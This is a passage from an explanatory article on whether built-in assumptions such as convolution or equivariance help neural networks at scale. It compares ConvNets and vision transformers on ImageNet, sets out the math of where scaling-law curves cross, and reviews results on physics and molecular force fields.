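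The networks also differed in ways that could favour either side. NFNets had about a billion more images to train on, but Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them at 384×384 pixels and tested them at 480×480, while the three transformers used 518×518. For SoViT-400m/14, going from 384 to 518 pixels raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also chose their fine-tuning settings on held-out training images and note that choosing them on the test images would have raised all their scores. Smith and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs. A flaw in their data pipeline may also have shown some images too rarely after a run restarted, which would have hurt the NFNets if it had any effect. These differences are all small, but so are the gaps in the table, where a tenth of a point is 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

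The bigger problem is that ImageNet accuracy is close to its ceiling. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to frozen features, ViT-g/14 led the much smaller ViT-L/16 by only 0.2 points on ImageNet's ReaL labels but by 4.2 on ObjectNet. So two networks can tie near 90% on ImageNet and still differ considerably on harder images. Smith and colleagues reported no accuracy on any labelled test other than ImageNet.

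The tie still counts against the claim that convolution's assumptions become harmful with scale. If those assumptions were a serious handicap, an unmodified 2021 design trained on 4 billion images with 110,000 core-hours should have fallen clearly behind, and it did not. But the ceiling could easily hide a small handicap, and nobody in this comparison trained a convolutional network with ViT-G/14's budget.

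### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, examined how models with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ on other tasks. They compared a ConvNeXt and a ViT-B/16 of almost the same size, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and both 85.5% accurate on ImageNet. They fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features on 19 other datasets, where ConvNeXt averaged 71.0% and the transformer 67.8%. The gap was widest, at 4.6 points, on "structured" tasks such as counting objects or judging distance.

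ConvNeXt also did better on computer-generated images, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its accuracy held up better when the researchers shifted, rescaled or changed the resolution of the test images. Shifting reduced accuracy only slightly for all the networks, including the transformers, although translation equivariance ought to help there. The transformer had the advantage on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which it classified by shape more often. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that convolution's local filters make a network rely more on texture.

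Architecture may not be the cause of all these differences. The study used existing models, so it could not control the number or quality of their training images, and the two architectures had different training recipes. When the comparison was repeated with networks trained by CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, both architectures averaged 72.2% on the 19 datasets. The difference in shape preference also shrank, and among the largest CLIP models it reversed, with ConvNeXt ahead by almost ten points. Because the direction of that difference changes with the training method, it is hard to attribute to convolution.

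### Why vision transformers became the default

If accuracy was roughly equal, transformers must have overtaken convolutional networks because of other advantages. Smith and colleagues mention that a transformer can use similar components for images, text and other kinds of data. Isaac Robinson, a researcher at the computer-vision company Roboflow, adds in the talk *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* (AI Engineer, 2026) that developers have put enormous pre-training efforts into vision transformers specifically, and that these models benefit from software written to make language models faster.

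Masked pre-training illustrates the first advantage. The developer hides many of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest. A transformer can leave the hidden patches out of its sequence, which also saves compute, whereas an ordinary convolution needs a complete grid. This makes the method less convenient for convolutional networks, but ConvNeXt V2 uses an adapted version, so Robinson's claim that it cannot be applied to them at all goes too far. *Masked Pretraining for CNNs* reports that the largest ConvNeXt V2 model reached 88.9% on ImageNet, against 88.8% for a transformer of similar size that needed 27% more computation.

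Training may also make some built-in assumptions unnecessary. Hiera, a vision transformer from Meta, began as a model with many image-specific components. These were removed one by one, with masked pre-training used to teach the network what they had supplied, and the simpler model was faster.

Attention slows down more than convolution as images get larger, because it compares every pair of patches. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the image's side length, while a convolution's grows with the square, so doubling the side length multiplies the computation by 16 for attention and by four for convolution.

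At ordinary image sizes this hardly matters, because attention is a small part of a transformer's computation. In each layer of ViT-Base, the trained matrices take about 7.1 million multiplications per token, whatever the image size. Comparing a token with all T tokens and averaging their values takes another 1,536 × T multiplications, which is only about 4% of the matrices' total at 224×224 pixels. The two totals are equal at 4,608 tokens, or an image of roughly 1,090×1,090 pixels. For a 4096×2048 image, attention would take seven times as much computation as the rest of the layer. FlashAttention, one of the speed-ups from language models, makes attention run faster on graphics chips but doesn't change how the number of comparisons grows.

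Neither architecture clearly uses less memory. Wightman and colleagues found that, on the same graphics card, a trained DeiT-S used 41% less memory than a trained ResNet-50 but processed 31% fewer images per second. During training, Liu and colleagues' single-resolution ConvNeXt needed 7.7 GB and the matching ViT-Base needed 9.1 GB. These measurements are from 2021 and 2022, before vision software made wide use of faster attention.

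In a post on X copied on the page *efficient real time image architecture*, LeCun calls vision transformers "way too slow and inefficient" for real-time processing of high-resolution images and video, though he adds that his own team uses them. He recommends convolutions in the early layers and attention in the later ones, where the features represent objects. This is essentially the hybrid design that did well at small compute budgets in 2020.

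### What current systems use

Meta's Segment Anything models, which outline the objects in an image, have gone back and forth between simple and specialised designs. AI Engineer recounts that the first used a plain vision transformer with masked pre-training, the second used the more specialised Hiera, and the third uses Perception Encoder, a backbone with very extensive pre-training. Robinson sees this as an example of the bitter lesson, with the field returning to "the simple thing that scales well". But he also says the plain transformer won partly because so much pre-training and software already existed for it. Those advantages are a good reason for an engineer to choose it, but they also make its success only weak evidence that convolution's assumptions hurt performance.

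Convolution is still used where hardware is limited. MobileSAM, a smaller version of the first Segment Anything model, replaced the plain transformer with TinyViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. Robinson put the third Segment Anything model at about 800 million parameters and 300 milliseconds per run on a T4, a low-power data-centre chip. That is about three images a second, too slow for many cameras and robots. Developers can now get modern pre-training in a convolutional network. DINOv3, Meta's family of general-purpose vision encoders, which Robinson cites as an example of powerful transformer pre-training, also comes in ConvNeXt versions.

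## Does a built-in assumption change the rate of improvement or only its level?

The largest NFNet and a vision transformer tied at roughly 110,000 core-hours, but which would do better at ten times that budget depends on how fast each network's error falls. If error follows a·x^(−b), where x is data or compute, a built-in assumption can change the level a, the slope b, or both. If it lowers only a, it reduces error by the same percentage at every x. If the slopes differ, the network with the larger b eventually has the lower error, even if its a is higher.

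### When two error curves cross

If two networks have the same slope b, the ratio of their errors is the same at every scale. The network with the higher level, a₂, needs (a₂/a₁)^(1/b) times as much compute to reach any given error. An engineer can weigh that fixed multiplier against other advantages, such as faster software, and reach the same conclusion at any scale.

If the slopes differ, the curves are straight lines with different steepness on logarithmic axes, so they cross exactly once. Setting the two errors equal gives the crossover point:

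$$a_1x^{-b_1} = a_2x^{-b_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\right)^{1/(b_2-b_1)}$$

Take an invented example in arbitrary units. A convolutional network has error 0.30·x^(−0.20), and a vision transformer starts worse but improves faster, with error 0.45·x^(−0.30). They cross at x = 1.5^10, or about 58. The crossover moves a very long way if the transformer's slope is slightly lower:

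| Transformer's slope | Crossover point |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 58 |
| 0.25 | about 3,300 |
| 0.22 | about 640 million |
| 0.20 | none: the transformer always needs 7.6 times as much compute |

Real error curves also flatten towards a floor. If both networks have the same floor, the formula still holds for the error above it. But a hard assumption that is false could give the network built on it a higher floor. Sutton's prediction that progress with built-in knowledge levels off fits this case best. Over a limited range of scales, a higher floor is easy to mistake for a shallower slope.

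The large image studies by Zhai and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues each traced the scaling curve of only one architecture, so they don't settle whether a built-in assumption changes the rate of improvement or only its level.

### One learning curve, many slopes

Even one network's slope is hard to estimate. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) pre-trained a ViT-B/16 on JFT-300M and tracked its ten-shot ImageNet error. They fitted a power law with a floor to the part of the curve up to 500 million images seen. Slopes from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well, because changes in the level and floor can offset a change in slope.

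A slope of 0.24 gave the best fit, but a slope of 0.40 best predicted the network's actual error between 1 and 2 billion images. Ten times as many images would cut the error above the floor by 42% with a slope of 0.24 and by 60% with a slope of 0.40. This uncertainty of 0.16 is larger than the difference between the two slopes in the invented example.

The estimated slope depends on the choice of formula too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed one that also describes the slow start, when a network is barely better than guessing. It gave the best predictions in more than 70% of their 72 image tasks and produced steeper slopes than the usual formulas.

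They applied it to two sizes each of ResNet, vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts images into patches but mixes them with trained matrices instead of attention. Within each family, the larger model had the steeper slope. The slope therefore depends on model size as well as architecture, so a fair comparison of architectures has to match sizes. These six models don't allow that, since the larger ResNet has 494 million parameters and the larger transformer 110 million. In language models, however, the slope became slightly shallower as size increased.

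### Matched comparisons at several scales

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) came closer to a matched test in *ViTamin*. They compared ViT, ConvNeXt and the hybrid CoAtNet, using CLIP training on image-text pairs from a public collection of about 1.28 billion. They trained each at roughly 25, 85 and 300 million parameters, on 128 million, 512 million or 1.28 billion samples. They then measured zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, for which a model matches each image to a written class name without further training.

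The table gives the results at 1.28 billion samples. The last column adds the reported gains to the base scores.

| Network | Base size | Gain from base to large | Large size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 65.6% | 6.3 points | 71.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.3% | 4.9 points | 70.2% |
| CoAtNet (hybrid) | 68.5% | 2.8 points | 71.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is generally the best of the three and that ViT scales best with parameters. Both conclusions fit the table, where CoAtNet led by about three points at base size but ViT had caught up at the large size. Measured as a reduction in error, the gains are about 18% for ViT, 14% for ConvNeXt and 9% for CoAtNet, which is the same order as in points.

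This looks like a difference in slope, but there are other possible causes:

- The largest CoAtNet needed so much memory that Chen and colleagues had to halve its batch size, which may have hurt it.
- ConvNeXt's final feature map has one position for every 32×32 pixels, while ViT/16 has one for every 16×16. ConvNeXt beat ViT/32, which has the same resolution as ConvNeXt, and lost to ViT/16. Resolution may therefore explain ConvNeXt's deficit better than convolution does.
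- The comparison matches parameters, not compute, and the two can differ widely, as they do between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32.

Chen and colleagues then built a hybrid, also called ViTamin, with a few light convolutional layers followed by many transformer layers. It performed best at every model size and amount of data they tested. The large version beat ViT-L/14 by two points with the same training scheme and number of tokens. So CoAtNet's weak gain is probably specific to that design, and convolution in early layers can still help at 300 million parameters. However, ViTamin also changed the transformer layers, so convolution may not account for all of the improvement.

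Transformers such as DiT had largely displaced convolutional designs in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. But *DiC* (2025) reports that a model built from 3×3 convolutions performs no worse than diffusion transformers and generates images considerably faster. *DiCo* (2025) reports state-of-the-art generation from another purely convolutional design. These results are good evidence that convolution remains competitive, but they compare performance at particular model sizes and training lengths, so they don't show which architecture improves faster with scale.

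### When the ranking changes with scale

Differences in scaling are clearer in language models. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models from ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture varied with scale. The Evolved Transformer, a combination of convolutions and attention designed by automated search, slightly beat the plain transformer at the smallest size but fell behind from the base size upwards. The plain transformer scaled best overall, although some variants scored better at particular sizes.

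The fitted slope of pre-training performance against compute was 0.54 for the plain transformer and 0.32 for a network using lightweight convolutions. When the convolutional network grew from 741 million to 2.3 billion parameters, its pre-training score barely improved and its score on the SuperGLUE language tests fell from 65.6 to 64.1. The plain transformer's SuperGLUE score rose from 78.3 to 81.5 over a similar increase in size. We would expect this pattern if convolution's built-in focus on nearby words were harmful, which makes sense for text, where a word often depends on another one far away.

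These slopes are rough because each comes from only a few model sizes, all trained for the same number of steps. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled the largest Switch Transformer badly, which probably lowered that architecture's slope.

A built-in assumption can hurt small models more than large ones, contrary to the usual account in which assumptions help small models and hold back large ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, merged a transformer's attention and MLP layers into a single, less constrained kind of layer. The merged network clearly outperformed the standard design at small sizes, but its lead became marginal at about 300 million parameters. They attribute this to the standard design's rigid division of parameters between attention and the MLP, which hurts small models more.

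### How weight sharing can double the slope

Theory shows that a correct assumption can change the rate of improvement. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studies artificial sequences with a tree structure. A hidden symbol expands into two symbols by one of m rules, each of those symbols expands again, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. The network has to predict the last token. The rules at each level are the same at every position, so weight sharing is an exactly correct assumption for these data.

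To use more of the sequence, a network must infer deeper levels of the tree from correlations between tokens. These correlations weaken with distance, so each further level takes more data. A convolutional network shares weights across positions, so it can learn a rule where the correlation is strongest and apply it everywhere, whereas a transformer has to detect the weaker correlations too. In the theory, each further level multiplies the data needed by m² for a transformer and by m for a convolutional network.

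In one of their experiments, m was 4 and each new level cut the error above the floor to a quarter. The convolutional network was predicted to need four times as much data for each new level, giving a slope of 1, and the transformer 16 times as much, giving a slope of 0.5. The measured curves matched both predictions. Changing the transformer's optimiser shifted its curve sideways but did not change its slope.

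Cagnetta and colleagues also tested a network with local connections but separate weights at each position. It improved as fast as the convolutional network for the first two steps, then at the transformer's rate. Weight sharing therefore caused most of the convolutional network's faster improvement, and locality alone gave only an early advantage.

The test was as favourable to convolution as possible, because the filters matched the branches of the tree exactly. The transformer was also simplified, with no MLP layers. The result shows that a correct assumption can keep helping at every scale, but photographs don't come from a tree with identical rules at every position.

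### Exact symmetries in physics

Some physical problems come close to this ideal. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. If the whole scene rotates, the correct prediction rotates with it. They compared a standard transformer with one built to be equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, using budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations.

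The equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the standard one at every compute budget. The fitted laws for loss as a function of compute C were 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant transformer and 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard one. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes, 0.212 to 0.267 and 0.213 to 0.284, overlap almost completely, so the experiment shows a difference in level but not in slope. With slopes near 0.25, halving the loss takes about 16 times as much compute.

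Taken literally, the central estimates cross because the standard transformer's slope is slightly steeper. The crossover formula puts the crossover at about 10^27 operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. Other slopes within the intervals would give no crossover, so this number has no practical meaning.

The result also depends on whether x is the amount of training data, model size or compute. With training data, the equivariant network had a much steeper slope than the non-equivariant one (0.73 compared with 0.38). With model size, its slope was shallower (0.35 compared with 0.91). The two differences nearly cancel when a compute budget is divided between data and model size. A claim that an assumption "improves scaling" therefore means little unless it specifies which of these quantities is being scaled.

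The equivariant network's lead grew when training examples were scarce. Randomly rotating and shifting the examples closed that gap, provided the standard transformer could train on them thousands of times. With unlimited fresh data, this augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network kept its advantage in compute. That advantage may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

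### Conflicting results for molecules

A later study did find different slopes for neural force fields, which are networks that predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four of these networks on up to 34 million molecules. All four treat atoms as points that exchange messages with their neighbours.

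| Network | Treatment of rotation | Slope against compute |
|---|---|---|
| MPNN | none built in | 0.142 |
| EGNN | equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 |
| eSEN | equivariant, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 |

With these slopes, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies eSEN's relative advantage over the unconstrained MPNN by 1.8. The order was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. Neither augmentation nor an extra loss that penalised breaking the symmetry changed the MPNN's slope. They conclude that developers should not leave a model to learn basic symmetries on its own, especially at scale.

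Their table suggests a narrower conclusion, that the richness of the geometric features matters more than the symmetry itself. EGNN has exact rotational symmetry built in, yet its slope is barely steeper than that of the unconstrained network. Most of the range in slopes is among networks that all have this symmetry, and within eSEN, more detailed features also steepened the slope. The stated confidence intervals are narrow (0.401 to 0.406 for eSEN), but they assume a floor of zero and cover only models that fit on one 40 GB graphics card.

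The unconstrained baseline may also have been weak, as the early ResNets were. It got worse when made deeper, a known problem for this type of network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because training them was unstable. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a plain transformer successfully by first training it on a coarse version of the targets. Its only inputs were atom types, coordinates, and the molecule's charge and spin. With one billion parameters, it was competitive with eSEN on energies and forces at matched training compute.

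Kreiman and colleagues' transformer also learned a form of locality, as vision transformers do. Attention between atoms weakened with distance and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of physics-based networks usually set a cutoff by hand. Fits to models with up to 90 million parameters correctly predicted the performance of one with 306 million. But the researchers did not compare the slope of those fits with an equivariant network's, so their result is another tie at one budget. The result makes it unlikely that every unconstrained network scales as badly as the MPNN, but it does not show that the plain transformer's slope equals eSEN's.

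Both approaches remain viable in later work. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains a general-purpose transformer with an objective that encourages its internal features to rotate with the input. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) extends an unconstrained network to properties such as molecular dipoles. Larger versions of this network were more accurate and broke rotational symmetry less, and the network matched or beat released reference models while using less compute to run. An equivariant design can therefore improve faster with training compute but still take more compute to use.

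### Why photographs are different

Cranmer argues in *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025) that the choice between priors and scale is a false one. In the rigid-body experiment, for example, both networks were transformers with built-in assumptions. Neither depended on the order in which it received the parts of a scene, and both had to move each object as a rigid whole, a constraint that improved results substantially in early tests. The equivariant network added one more assumption to a design that already scaled well.

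Exact physical symmetries avoid the main risk of a hard assumption, which is that it may be false. A molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way the molecule faces, so more data will never reveal an exception. The designer still has to state the symmetry correctly. Falling objects seem to break rotational symmetry because gravity has a direction. Brehmer and colleagues restored the symmetry by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

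Convolution's assumptions are only approximately true of photographs, where skies tend to be at the top and subjects near the middle. The steeper slopes from exact symmetries therefore don't necessarily carry over. If the approximation hurts performance, the effect should appear as a slightly higher error floor at very large scale, where ImageNet scores are already hard to interpret.
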